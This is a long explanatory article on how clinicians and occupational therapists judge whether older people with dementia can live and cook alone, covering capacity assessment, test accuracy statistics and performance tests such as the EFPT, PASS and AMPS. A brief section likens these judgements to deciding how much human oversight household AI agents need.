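# Clinical tests of safe independent living as models for deciding when household agents can work unsupervised

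## What is being decided when a person is judged safe to live and cook alone?

A judgement of safe independent living is a clinical opinion on whether a person can live alone without an unacceptable risk of harm. Hospitals often need one before an older patient with known or suspected dementia goes home. Much of the evidence comes from occupational therapists, who specialise in everyday tasks such as washing, dressing and cooking. They watch the patient do a household task, ask the patient and relatives how the patient manages at home, or do both.

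Mrs Carter (a pseudonym) was 90 and lived alone in sheltered accommodation, housing for older people with some support on site. *Going home?* (Poole, Bond and colleagues, 2014) followed her and 28 other patients on three hospital wards in the north of England. All 29 had dementia or another cognitive impairment, and it was uncertain where each would live next. Mrs Carter told the researchers that nobody came in to help her and that she could manage her few rooms. Her daughter said that someone came three times a day for the medication, and that grandsons put out meals but Mrs Carter did not eat them and was getting thinner. When the occupational therapist visited the flat with her, Mrs Carter said she did all her own cooking, from fresh. But she struggled to make a hot drink. She could not work out how many she was making or how full the kettle had to be, and she asked, "What happens now?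 What are we doing?" She went from hospital to a residential home.

The ward team treated the therapist's report as the firmer evidence on whether Mrs Carter had the mental capacity to choose where she lived. But as Poole and colleagues point out, the therapist had assessed a practical skill, not Mrs Carter's capacity to make that choice.

### Who judges, and what can follow

Traditionally a physician, psychiatrist or psychologist gave the formal opinion on capacity, sometimes with advice from the rest of the team. *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* (Usher and Stapleton, 2022), a focus-group study of 52 Irish occupational therapists, reports that Irish law now gives the task to whichever health professional has expertise in the matter at hand. Other people can supply useful information. *Discharge Capacity* (2019), from the Academy of Consultation-Liaison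 Psychiatry (ACLP), a body of psychiatrists who work with medically ill patients, summarises a paper by Naalla Schreiber and colleagues on what each can contribute. A social worker can find out whether the home has food and working utilities. Nurses know whether the patient can wash and dress. The family may know about pots left burning on the stove.

The choice is wider than home or a care home. NHS England's *Model discharge pathway* sorts patients into four groups:

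- Pathway 0: home, with no new help.
- Pathway 1: home with new support, such as rehabilitation or visits from a district nurse.
- Pathway 2: a temporary bed outside the main hospital, often for up to about six weeks.
- Pathway 3: a new place in a residential or nursing home, for people likely to need care around the clock, and only in exceptional circumstances.

England's statutory *Hospital discharge and community support guidance* (2024) also rules out a first move straight from hospital into a permanent care home in all but exceptional circumstances. The patient should have a chance to recover somewhere temporary before anyone assesses their long-term needs.

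Pathway 1 includes a wide range of arrangements. *Ethical dilemmas concerning autonomy* describes Miss G, who had dementia and lived alone, with home nurses visiting three times a day and an aide coming weekly to clean and shop. Families can also change the kitchen. Two of the measures in *Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home* are replacing the stove with a microwave and fitting a device that cuts off the gas or electricity after a set time or at a set temperature.

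The support people get depends partly on what is available locally. One of Usher and Stapleton's therapists described patients who received 168 hours of care a week in a nursing home because nobody could find them seven hours a week of home care. Of the 29 patients in Poole and colleagues' study, ten went home, 18 went into care homes and one died in hospital. Those figures show how much the judgement can matter, but they come from 2008 and 2009 and from patients whose return home was already in doubt, so they don't indicate how often dementia ends in a care home.

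### Ability, capacity and harm

Deciding whether someone is "safe to go home" means answering at least three questions, and the answers can differ for the same person.

One question is whether she is able to make the meal, take the right tablets and pay the bill. An assessor can settle this by watching her, at least for that task on that day.

Another question is whether the person can understand what living at home would involve and make a choice about it. Clinicians call this residence capacity, a form of decision-making capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, assessors consider whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. American psychiatrists similarly assess understanding, reasoning, appreciation (seeing how the facts apply to oneself) and the ability to express a choice. To test appreciation,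 a psychiatrist might ask patients what they would do if they fell and could not get up.

Someone can be unable to do a task and still have the capacity to make decisions about it. A therapist in Usher and Stapleton's study gave the example of a person who cannot manage their medication but can decide who should help them with it. A person with capacity may also choose badly. According to ACLP, such a patient has the right to refuse a safe discharge plan, even when refusing is against their best interest.

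The two questions overlap when the decision is about where to live. When a patient is deciding about a drug or an operation, the assessor can usually judge capacity from what the patient says. For residence capacity, ACLP considers a check of actual functioning essential, because patients with cognitive impairment often lack insight into their deficits and overstate what they can do. *Is This Older Adult Safe to Live Independently?* (Binder, Brown and Jindal, 2023) describes a 79-year-old man who wanted to return to his childhood home, which was empty and reportedly in disrepair. He scored 26 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, just inside the normal range. But he needed help with all of the more complex household tasks, did not recognise that he did, and could not outline a plan for getting the round-the-clock help he needed. The doctors concluded that he lacked capacity, not simply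 because he needed help but because he could not take that need into account.

Cognitive scores are a poor substitute for this judgement. Among Poole and colleagues' patients, the clinical team judged that Mr Saddler, who scored 14 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and orientation, had capacity, and that Mr Collier, who averaged 28, lacked it. The researchers warn that different staff gave the test at different times, and may have given it wrongly at least once. Mr Collier's home was squalid, and he put off every offer of carers or rehousing. The team read this as a lack of insight. He went into residential care against his express wish, and three months later he said he felt tricked.

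Poole and colleagues think that worry about the outcome drove that assessment more than Mr Collier's mental functioning did. The Irish therapists describe the same pattern, in which clinicians test a patient's capacity if the patient objects to the plan but not if the patient goes along with it. The worry has some basis. A nurse in one of Poole and colleagues' focus groups knew of a woman who had passed a brief capacity assessment and was living in conditions the nurse thought very unsafe. That is a reason to worry about harm, but it doesn't settle whether the woman could decide for herself.

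The remaining question is whether the person will come to harm. *Validity of pre-discharge functional measures for predicting harm in older adults* (Douglas, 2011) defines safety as the avoidance of harm or injury to both person and property. From here on, an incident of harm means injury, or loss of or damage to property, that results from self-neglect or disorientation. Harm depends on many things besides ability. Someone who knows they cannot cook and eats delivered meals will not start a fire at the stove, but a competent cook may start one by forgetting a pan while on the phone.

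The risk at home is also easy to misjudge. *Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home* cites evidence that health professionals have overestimated the fire risk for this group by at least half, and that they worry more about how bad an event would be than how likely it is. The alternatives to living at home also carry risks. A longer hospital stay can lead to infection, delirium and falls, and ACLP lists demoralisation and loss of privacy among the risks of a nursing home.

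### Watching, asking the person, asking a relative

Clinicians divide everyday tasks into two groups. Activities of daily living (ADL) are basic self-care tasks, such as washing, dressing, eating and using the toilet. Instrumental activities of daily living (IADL) are the more complex tasks that living alone requires, such as cooking, shopping, paying bills and managing medicines. IADL depend more on executive function, the mental abilities used to start, plan, order, monitor and finish a task. Mrs Carter's trouble with the kettle looks like a problem with executive function.

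There are three common ways to find out how someone manages. In a performance-based assessment, an assessor watches the person carry out real or simulated tasks and scores what happens. In an interview-based assessment, the assessor scores what the person says about their abilities, or about what they would do in a given situation. An informant report is a relative's or carer's account of how the person functions.

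*Nonwearable Sensor-Based In-Home Assessment of Subtle Daily Behavioral Changes* (Yamasaki and Kumagai, 2021) sets out how each method has a weakness that the others partly cover. Watching the person is the most objective, but it takes time and money, covers only a few tasks, and usually happens in a clinic, where people may not perform as they do at home. Asking the person is easiest, but it fails when dementia has damaged their insight, and those are the cases that matter most here. A relative has seen the person at home over months, but may rate the same behaviour differently when exhausted, anxious or depressed. Therapists therefore tend to combine the methods. In Mrs Carter's case the methods disagreed, because she said that she coped, while her daughter's account and what happened with the kettle suggested otherwise.

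### How good is a score?

Many of these assessments end in a number, and researchers have a standard vocabulary for how far to trust it.

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when another assessor scores the person, or when someone repeats it later and the person has not changed. Researchers express reliability as a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement, and Swan, Speyer and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, give 0.70 as a sufficient value. They add that reliability is not evidence of validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, two assessors can give a man the same score for making toast even if that score doesn't predict whether he will leave the grill on.

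Convergent validity is agreement between a test and other tests meant to measure related things, such as a cooking test and a memory test. Predictive validity is agreement between a test score and what happens later. Predictive validity matters more for a discharge decision, but it takes more work to establish because researchers have to follow patients for months after they leave hospital and count their accidents.

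To see how the accuracy figures work, suppose 100 people take a kitchen test before going home to live alone, and 20 of them come to harm over the next six months.

| | Came to harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flagged them as unsafe | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Test passed them as safe | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags, here 8 of 20 (40%). Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the test passes, here 76 of 80 (95%).

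A test with a specificity of 95% can still miss most cases of harm. Here, 12 of the 20 people who came to harm had passed the test, but specificity is calculated only from the "did not" column, which leaves them out. A test that passed everybody would have a specificity of 100% and would miss every case of harm.

Predictive values are calculated along the rows instead, and they are closer to what a family wants to know. Of the 12 people with a flag, 8 came to harm, a positive predictive value of 67%. Of the 88 who passed, 76 stayed unharmed, a negative predictive value of 86%. Since 80 of the whole group of 100 stayed unharmed, a pass raised the estimated chance of staying unharmed only from 80% to 86%.

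Predictive values also change with how common the outcome is, while sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable for a given test and cut-off (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*). If the same invented test is given to 1,000 healthier people, of whom 40 will come to harm, it correctly flags 16 of those 40 and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960. Only a quarter of the flags are now correct. The negative predictive value rises to 97%, even though the test still misses 60% of the people who come to harm.

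Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the assessors demand a better performance for a pass, they might flag 16 of the original 20, but also 24 of the 80 who would have been fine. Sensitivity would double to 80% and specificity would drop to 70%. Monaghan and colleagues show the same trade-off in real data on a prostate cancer marker, where raising the cut-off lowered sensitivity from 98% to 72% and raised specificity from 16% to 57%.

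The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a test across all its possible cut-offs, so even a good AUC does not show which cut-off to use. It is the chance that the test ranks a random person with the outcome as worse than a random person without it. In the example, pairing each of the 20 harmed people with each of the 80 unharmed gives 1,600 pairs. If the harmed person has the worse score in 1,200 of them, and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

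The right cutoff depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag only triggers a longer assessment, false alarms do little harm and high sensitivity is worth having. The case for specificity is much stronger when a flag sends someone to a nursing home, because a false alarm then makes that person lose their home. The same score can serve both purposes, which is one reason to check what the clinicians meant to do with the result when reading any accuracy figure.

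### Household agents and grades of oversight

A similar decision arises for household agents, which are AI systems that act in a home through a robot body or connected appliances such as an oven. Oversight means that a human approves the agent's actions, watches them or can stop them while it works, and the degree of oversight can vary.

Under the strictest oversight, a human approves each step, so the agent asks before switching on a burner and waits for a yes. With less oversight, the human watches and can step in, but the agent does not wait for approval. With less still, the human is on call in another room or by phone, which helps only if someone or something notices the trouble in time and raises the alarm. With no oversight, the human is absent, and nobody sees the pan until they come home. A patient's options range similarly from having a therapist beside them, to having a relative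 in the next room, to having a carer who can come when called, to living alone with no help.

A household agent may need a different one of these grades of supervision for each task, and reducing its supervision requires evidence. That evidence could be how it performed while someone watched, how it answered questions about what it would do, or what happened in other people's kitchens.

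## How do performance-based tests score a person doing a household task?

Performance-based tests specify the task, the help an assessor may give, and how to score the performance, to reduce variation between assessors. Without these rules, a therapist might watch a patient make a cup of tea, then note an impression of whether the patient can cook. A colleague might ask the same patient for an omelette, give more hints, and reach a different conclusion.

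Douglas calls this a "top-down" approach, because the therapist starts from an everyday task and works back to the abilities behind it. In a "bottom-up" approach, the therapist tests one ability at a time, such as memory, usually with pen and paper, and infers from the results how the person will cope at home. A top-down test lets the therapist see several abilities working together in a fairly natural setting, but it is harder to standardise because the result depends on what the assessor notices and what they consider normal performance.

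The four tests below differ in what the assessor rates and even in which direction is good.

| Test | Household tasks | What the assessor rates | Best score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Function Performance Test (EFPT) | Four set tasks | Help needed | 0 out of 100 | 30 to 45 minutes |
| Cognitive Performance Test (CPT) | Seven set tasks | Help needed | 6 on a scale from 1 | About 45 minutes |
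| Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills (PASS) | Up to 26 tasks | Independence, safety and adequacy, separately | 3 on a scale from 0 | 1.5 to 3 hours for the full set |
| Assessment of Motor and Process Skills (AMPS) | Two familiar tasks, chosen with the person | The quality of 36 small actions | No fixed maximum | 30 to 60 minutes |

### Scoring the help a person needs

The EFPT grew out of the Kitchen Task Assessment, a test for people with dementia in which a clinician records how much support someone needs to finish a cooking task. Baum and Edwards (1993) described it in *Cognitive performance in senile dementia of the Alzheimer's type*. They collected data from 106 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and wanted the results to help carers judge how much support to give at home. Baum and other colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis later extended the idea to four tasks.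 The EFPT is in the public domain, and the university's *Executive Function Performance Test (EFPT)* page offers the manual for free.

The person makes oatmeal, uses the telephone, manages some medicines and pays bills, in that order. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Executive Function Performance Test*, from a Chicago rehabilitation hospital's series of summaries of clinical measures, describes an optional first step for people with severe cognitive impairment. They wash their hands, and if they cannot follow the directions, the assessor stops the test.

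Strokengine, a Canadian website on stroke rehabilitation, lists the equipment, which includes several items chosen to test whether the person notices a problem. The pan's handle gets hot. One medicine bottle is labeled with the person's name and another with someone else's, and both contain sugar-free candy. The two bills total $5 more than the account holds, and only one is due immediately. The oatmeal directions say to cook for two minutes, which gives the person time to use the timer and the assessor time to prompt someone who forgets it.

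In each task the assessor scores five components:

- Initiation: starting the task, by going to the table to collect what it needs.
- Organization: finding the right items and using them correctly.
- Sequencing: doing the steps in a sensible order, and moving attention from one to the next.
- Judgment and safety: avoiding or preventing danger.
- Completion: recognising that the task is over, by saying so or moving away.

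The score for each component is a cue level, meaning how much help the assessor had to give before the person could go on.

| Cue level | Help given | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | Indirect verbal guidance | "What might you need next?" |
| 2 | Gesture | Pointing at the measuring cup |
| 3 | Direct verbal assistance | "Turn the burner off" |
| 4 | Physical assistance | Guiding the person's hand |
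| 5 | Doing it for the person | Turning the burner off |

An invented patient, Mr Hall, is asked to make oatmeal. He reads the directions but doesn't start. The assessor asks what he might do first, and he goes to the materials table, so he scores 1 for initiation. He brings back the oats and a pan but no measuring cup. Asking what else he needs doesn't help, so the assessor points at the cup. He takes it and scores 2 for organization. Once the oats are in the water, he stirs them but leaves the timer on the table. Asking and pointing both fail, so she tells him to set it for two minutes, and he scores 3 for sequencing.

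When the timer goes off, Mr Hall reaches for the hot handle with his bare hand. The assessor has a duty to stop him, so instead of starting with a gentle question and working up, she takes hold of his wrist and guides it to the pot holder. This counts as physical assistance, so he scores 4 for judgment and safety. He then puts the pan on its pad, fills the bowl and says he has finished, so he scores 0 for completion. His five component scores add up to 10 out of 25 for cooking.

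Only the highest cue in each component counts. If Mr Hall had also left the burner on, and turned it off when the assessor told him to, he would still have scored 4 for safety. The assessor also doesn't count help that someone asks for because of a physical impairment. A man with a weak hand can ask her to lift the pan without affecting his score.

The four task scores add up to a total between 0 and 100. If Mr Hall managed the telephone, medicines and bills without help, his total would be 10. A woman who needed one gentle question for each of ten of the 20 component ratings, and was never in danger, would also total 10. A therapist can use the score sheet to tell them apart, but a doctor who sees only the totals can't.

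In the children's version of the Kitchen Task Assessment, described in the validation study *Executive Function in Young Children* (2025), the child makes play dough from an illustrated recipe. The assessor gives each level of cue twice before moving to a stronger one, then multiplies the number of cues by their level, so repeated small prompts add up. Two assessors' scores for 22 children agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC, a common measure of reliability) of 0.98.

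### What the EFPT scores look like in practice

In the main validation study, published in 2008, Baum and colleagues compared 73 people at least six months past a stroke with 22 healthy people. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab reports that the healthy group averaged 1.5 out of 100, the 59 people with mild stroke 7.9, and the 14 with moderate stroke 24.2. Both stroke groups needed the most help with sequencing. On judgment and safety, scored out of 20 across the four tasks, the healthy group averaged 0.1, the mild stroke group 1.3, and the moderate stroke group 4.1.

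Individuals varied a great deal within those groups. Among the people with mild stroke, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 8.4, larger than the average, so some must have needed almost no help while others needed a lot. A diagnosis of "mild stroke" is therefore a poor guide to how much help someone needs with bills and tablets, which is a good reason to watch them do these tasks.

The oatmeal task may be the weakest of the four at identifying cognitive problems. In a 2008 study of 74 people with multiple sclerosis and 35 healthy people, the healthy group averaged 1.7 on oatmeal and the patients with cognitive deficits averaged 2.8, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The bill-paying task separated the groups much better, with averages of 0.3 and 2.0. If healthy adults need prompts to make oatmeal, a person can need one because the recipe or kitchen is unfamiliar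 as well as because of an impairment.

Agreement between assessors seems good, but the evidence is limited. In the 2008 study, three trained raters scored ten people, with an ICC of 0.91 for the total, 0.94 for cooking and 0.79 for the telephone, all above the 0.70 that Swan and colleagues give as sufficient. But five of the ten people were healthy and the other five had had a mild stroke. The study included nobody from the moderate group, the patients for whom an assessor has to make the most decisions about when to step in and how much to help.

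It is also unclear how stable a score is from one week to the next. Strokengine found no study of test-retest reliability in people with stroke. Such a study would be hard to run because people learn the tasks, and Shirley Ryan AbilityLab recommends giving the test only once. In response, Hahn, Baum and colleagues developed alternative tasks and tried them with 25 people after a stroke and 25 healthy people, as reported in *Development of additional tasks for the executive function performance test*. New tasks let a therapist retest someone after rehabilitation without simply measuring their memory of the last session.

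There is better evidence that the scores correlate with related measures. In the 2008 study, people who needed more cues on the EFPT did worse on a broad rating of everyday functioning, with a correlation of 0.68 (ignoring the sign, since the scales run in opposite directions). The correlation was 0.59 with a story-recall test, but only 0.21 (not statistically significant) with the simpler half of a pencil-and-paper attention test.

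### Averaging across tasks: the CPT

The Cognitive Performance Test (CPT) also scores help, but Theressa Burns designed it for a narrower group, people with dementia. The person fills a medicine box, dresses, shops, makes toast, uses a telephone, washes and follows directions for a journey. The assessor rates each task from level 1 to 6 based on how much cueing and demonstration the person needed. The levels come from Allen's theory of cognitive levels, an occupational therapy framework that ranks how well people can use information to guide what they do.

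The final score is the average of the task scores, and it counts only if the person completes at least four tasks. Each level comes with a description of how much cueing someone at that level will probably need in daily life, which is more useful to a family than a number alone.

The average has the same weakness as the EFPT total. Suppose one woman scores 5 on six tasks and 2 on toast, while another scores 5 on four tasks and 4 on three. Both average about 4.6. According to Douglas, therapists are not supposed to interpret single tasks, because the test is meant to measure overall functioning. That rule is reasonable, since anyone can do badly on one task for reasons that have little to do with dementia. But relatives deciding whether to disconnect the stove would surely want to know about the first woman's low score on toast.

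For the CPT, Douglas reports high agreement between assessors and between repeated tests in two studies of people with Alzheimer's disease. An earlier review by Douglas and two colleagues graded this evidence as adequate and the equivalent evidence for AMPS as excellent. In Douglas's own sample of 47 older hospital patients, CPT scores correlated moderately with other cognitive measures and did not vary with age or years of education. Douglas included the CPT partly because it costs about $200, compared with around $750 for AMPS at the time, and needs no special training.

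### Scoring safety on its own: the PASS

The Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills (PASS) directly addresses the problem of Mr Hall's hot pan. Most of its 26 tasks are more complex household tasks (IADL), and the rest cover moving around and basic self-care. Fourteen of the IADL tasks, such as managing medicines or paying a bill, depend mainly on thinking. Therapists can pick the tasks that matter for a given patient and use a template to write new ones. The test has one version for the clinic and another for the home, where people use their own equipment.

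Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills* describes a test whose tasks break down into 163 subtasks. The assessor rates each subtask from 0 to 3, with 3 the best, for independence, safety and adequacy. Independence depends on how much help the person needed and how often. Safety covers risks to the person or the surroundings. Adequacy covers how efficiently the person worked and how good the result was. A task's independence score is the average over its subtasks, while its safety and adequacy scores are each the lowest rating on any subtask.

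Suppose a woman cooks soup on the stove, a task we can divide into ten subtasks. She needs one small prompt, so she scores 3 for independence on nine subtasks and 2 on the other, an average of 2.9. She is also safe in nine subtasks, but in the other she lays a tea towel next to the lit burner and walks away, so the assessor gives her 0 for safety on that subtask. Her overall safety score under the PASS rule is 0, even though her average would be 2.7, close to perfect.

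Separate scores matter because people can fail in different ways and need different help. A man who has to be reminded of every step but never does anything risky may be fine with delivered meals, or with a daughter who cooks alongside him. A woman who cooks without help but forgets to turn off the gas may need a device that shuts off the stove. On a test that measures only how much help people need, she could score better than the man. A third person might be slow and messy and make lumpy soup without needing help or being in danger.

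The independence average can also make a performance look better than it was, because the task has so many subtasks that a few prompts hardly change the average. In a 2014 study of 77 people with Parkinson's disease but no dementia, participants averaged 2.94 out of 3 for preparing a meal, although they needed about three cues each.

Taking the lowest rating as the safety score also has a drawback. Misjudging one subtask can change the whole score, and a longer task offers more chances for a low rating. Assessors therefore need to agree on when something is unsafe, and the figures on their agreement are less reassuring than they first appear.

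In one study, assessors gave the same rating 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks, but the average kappa values were only 0.29 to 0.43. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two figures can differ this much when nearly all the people tested do well on almost every task.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two assessors watch 100 subtasks and note only whether there was a problem. One finds five problems and the other finds six. They agree on 93 of the subtasks, but in 91 of those neither saw a problem. They agree on only two of the nine subtasks where at least one of them saw a problem, and kappa is about 0.33. So a high percentage of agreement may come mostly from the uneventful parts of the task, and a family can learn little from it about whether a second therapist would have noticed the tea towel.

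For safety, other research found 93% agreement in the clinic and 97% at home, but the summary doesn't include a kappa. When people repeated the test, the ICC for safety was 0.89 in the clinic and 0.90 at home. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab lists identical retest figures under dementia, depression, heart failure and osteoarthritis, so they look like one set of results entered several times and shouldn't count as four separate confirmations.

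### Correcting for the task and the assessor: AMPS

In the three tests above, a person's score depends partly on which assessor they get and how hard the tasks are. The Assessment of Motor and Process Skills (AMPS) includes a statistical correction for both.

The therapist first interviews the person, then picks six or eight suitable tasks from a list of at least 80. Together they choose two tasks that the person knows how to do and considers important. The therapist then watches the person do both tasks and rates many small actions.

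Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Assessment of Motor and Process Skills* lists 16 motor items and 20 process items (Douglas, using an earlier manual, lists 15 motor items). Motor items concern moving oneself and objects, such as walking and lifting. Process items concern choosing and using tools, ordering the steps, and adapting when something goes wrong. The therapist rates each item from no problem to a severe problem, considering effort, efficiency, safety and independence. The therapist rates only what happened, not its cause, so a woman who opens three cupboards before she finds the cups gets the same rating whether the reason is poor memory or poor eyesight.

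The raw ratings are not valid scores. A computer program converts them into two measures, one for motor and one for process ability, using a Rasch model. This is a family of statistical models that put a person's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British exam for physicians, compares the idea to a high jump, in which better jumpers are more likely to clear a higher bar. The simplest version is:

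log [P / (1 − P)] = ability − difficulty

If P is the chance of success, the odds are P / (1 − P), and the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 logits and the chance of success is 50%. When ability is 1 logit higher than difficulty, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the chance is 73%.

Examiners also differ in how strict they are, and many ratings have more than two levels. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, which deals with practical exams for medical students, gives a version with extra terms for the judge and for the steps of the rating scale. Researchers can subtract further terms in the same way, as *Assessment as Learning* does in a model of students marking each other's work. With a term for the household task, the model for AMPS is:

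log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = B − T − D − C − F(k)

- P(k) is the chance that the person gets rating k on an item, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the rating just below it. A higher k means a better performance.
- B is the person's ability, which is what the therapist wants to know.
- T is the difficulty of the task. Cooking a full meal has a higher T than pouring a glass of juice.
- D is the difficulty of the item, since some actions are harder to do well than others in any task.
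- C is the severity of the assessor. A strict assessor has a high C.
- F(k) is the difficulty of the step from rating k − 1 to rating k.

To illustrate the correction with invented numbers, suppose a man's process ability is 1.0, the task is of average difficulty (T = 0), the item is slightly hard (D = 0.2), the assessor is slightly strict (C = 0.3) and F(k) is 0. The right-hand side is then 0.5 logits, so if he gets one of the two ratings, the chance that it's the better one is about 62%. On a harder task, with T = 0.8, the right-hand side falls to −0.3 and the chance to 43%.

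He will get worse ratings on the harder task although he hasn't changed. In a real assessment, the program works backwards from the ratings, using estimates of T, D, C and F(k) to find the value of B that best fits them. Because it accounts for the harder task, it should arrive at roughly 1.0 both times. The difficulty estimates can draw on an international database, which held results from 148,158 people in one analysis published in 2012.

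In a 1999 study of 788 older adults with and without Alzheimer's disease, the average process measure was 1.7 logits for those without a disability, 0.6 for those with minimal dementia and −0.2 for those with more advanced dementia. The 1.1-logit gap between the first two groups means that, on the same item with the same assessor, the odds of getting the better of two neighbouring ratings are about three times as high for someone at the first group's average. Average motor ability differed less, at 2.8, 2.4 and 1.9 logits, which fits a disease that disrupts planning and memory earlier than movement. Clinicians also use cut-offs on these scales, and how much to trust them depends on what happens to people afterwards.

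The correction assumes that an assessor is equally strict with everyone. If an assessor is lenient in general but harsh with patients who seem confused, a single value of C will not correct for the difference. No model can make up for missing observations either. If neither chosen task involves the stove, the program can adjust for how easy the tasks were, but the therapist still hasn't seen the person near a burner.

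Repeated AMPS tests agree well. In 55 older people living in the community, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 for motor ability and 0.86 for process ability. Researchers usually check whether each AMPS assessor is consistent, rather than whether two assessors give the same ratings, as they do for the EFPT, because the AMPS model adjusts for how strict each assessor is. One study found that fewer than 2.5% of ratings departed clearly from what the model predicted. Another found a correlation of 0.93 when the same assessor rated people again. But these two studies, the ones Shirley Ryan AbilityLab lists for adults in the community, included only ten and 20 people, with an average age under 30. The larger one recruited only people without disabilities, and neither can show how consistently therapists rate confused people in their 80s.

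AMPS also requires more of therapists, who must take a certification course costing $795 to $995 and use software to calculate a result. *Stroke-specific executive function assessment* reviewed 17 performance-based tests for people with stroke and found the strongest evidence of reliability and validity for AMPS, the EFPT and the Multiple Errands Test, in which people run errands under a set of rules. Only AMPS had adequate evidence that it detects change in a patient over time.

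### Counting errors while someone cooks

Some researchers have built tests around cooking. The Rabideau Kitchen Evaluation, for people with brain injury, breaks making a sandwich and a hot drink into small steps and scores how much help the person needs with each. The Cooking Task, by Mathilde Chevignard and colleagues in France, is harder, and the assessor counts errors instead of scoring help.

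The person makes a chocolate cake and an omelette for two. The cake recipe is in a folder with several others, and there is no recipe for the omelette. The person has to use only the ingredients and utensils provided, act as if alone, and say when everything is ready. Hendry, Ownsworth and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Deficits Underlying Error Behavior on a Naturalistic Task*, took the test out of the hospital and into the home kitchens of 45 Australian adults with severe brain injuries. They filmed each session and counted five kinds of error:

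- leaving out a step or an ingredient;
- doing something unnecessary;
- using the wrong object or the wrong order;
- misjudging an amount, time or temperature;
- commenting or asking a question.

They also recorded whether the person completed both dishes, and whether they did anything dangerous.

The average session took 55 minutes and included about 50 errors, of which 21 were unnecessary actions and 14 were comments or questions. Picking up a bag of sugar and putting it down again counts as one error, as does leaving the flour out of the cake. The record of dangerous behaviour matters more for deciding whether someone can live alone. Twenty of the 45 people (44%) did at least one dangerous thing, such as taking the hot cake tin out of the oven with bare hands or putting a metal bowl in the microwave, and the researchers stepped in immediately. In an earlier pilot, 29% of people with severe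 brain injury did something dangerous, and none of the matched healthy people did.

A longer and more complicated task may give people more opportunities to get into trouble. In a 2017 study, 99 people with severe brain injury took the EFPT and averaged only 2.2 out of 25 on the oatmeal task and 1.9 out of 20 on judgment and safety across all four tasks. This is not a direct comparison, because the people were different and the two scales measure different things. Still, boiling oats for two minutes with an assessor ready to prompt does not show that someone can look after an oven and a frying pan for an hour.

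People who left out more steps when cooking did worse on tests of attention, memory and executive function, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5. People who misjudged amounts and times had similar difficulties, especially with memory and with ignoring distractions. Prior cooking experience explained 25% of the variation in omissions, and three cognitive tests together explained a further 16%. Someone who never cooked before an injury may therefore do badly for reasons unrelated to it, which is one reason to let people choose familiar tasks, as AMPS does.

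Neither cooking experience nor any of the cognitive tests was significantly related to dangerous behaviour. Hendry and colleagues suggest that the layout of the kitchen, distractions, tiredness or anxiety may have had more influence. Their sample was small, though, so they could have missed a weak link. With 45 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, and the strongest one for dangerous behaviour was 0.22. In earlier work with the hospital version, a single test of multitasking explained about 40% of the variation in dangerous behaviour, a much stronger link. The two studies had different patients, tests and kitchens, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Together they suggest that a therapist can't safely assume that someone with a decent score on a cognitive test will behave safely at the stove.

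Other research supports that caution. Doherty, Barker and colleagues (2015), in *The cooking task*, cite a 2003 study in which people with head injuries did as well as healthy people on standard tests but had more trouble cooking a meal. Real cooking takes a lot of preparation and supervision, so Doherty and colleagues built a tablet version in which 46 healthy adults had to time up to six dishes so that nothing burned or went cold. Scores were related to verbal comprehension, working out rules, and remembering to do things at the right time. The tablet test would be cheaper than real cooking, but it is doubtful that it can replace it. Hendry and colleagues cite a study of another computerised kitchen test, the Breakfast Task, in which scores were not significantly related to how well people prepared an actual meal.

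Assessors agree well on the number of errors in the Cooking Task, with an ICC of 0.93 in the hospital version and 0.96 at home. They agree less on some categories of error, such as omissions in the hospital version, where the ICC was 0.65, just below the usual standard. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 for the two yes-or-no judgements at home, danger and completion.

### What therapists do without a standard test

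Many therapists use none of these instruments. Douglas describes a national survey in which 247 Canadian occupational therapists together named 75 different cognitive measures, some of which were popular in one region but unused in another. Therapists who preferred to watch everyday tasks often used non-standardised assessments to predict how patients would function. Poulin and colleagues cite a Canada-wide survey in which therapists working with stroke patients rarely used tests of executive function.

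Time and money are plausible reasons. A therapist with a full ward can't give everyone a three-hour PASS. Shorter tests include the Kettle Test, which involves preparing hot drinks and takes less than 20 minutes.

An informal kitchen visit also has advantages. The therapist can choose a meal the patient actually eats, use the patient's own kettle, and follow up anything odd. If a patient puts the kettle on an electric hob, a good therapist will stop and find out whether the patient has a stovetop kettle at home. The home version of the PASS and the familiar tasks in AMPS keep some of this flexibility and still produce a score that a second therapist can check.

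Informal visits are weak because the therapist's help goes unrecorded. Suppose a therapist says "careful, that's hot" as the patient reaches for the pan. In the EFPT, this would probably be a direct verbal cue, scored 3 points for judgment and safety. In an informal visit, it is ordinary politeness, and the therapist may forget saying it and report that the patient made porridge independently. Informal visits also produce no scores for researchers to compare, so nobody knows how often two therapists watching the same patient would write different reports.

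## How do interview-based tests judge the same ability?

Interviews don't require a kitchen or ingredients. In a few minutes, an assessor can ask a patient or a relative how the patient has handled cooking, shopping and bills over several weeks, or what the patient would do if the heating failed. Some tests combine such questions with short practical tasks.

### Asking what the person does at home

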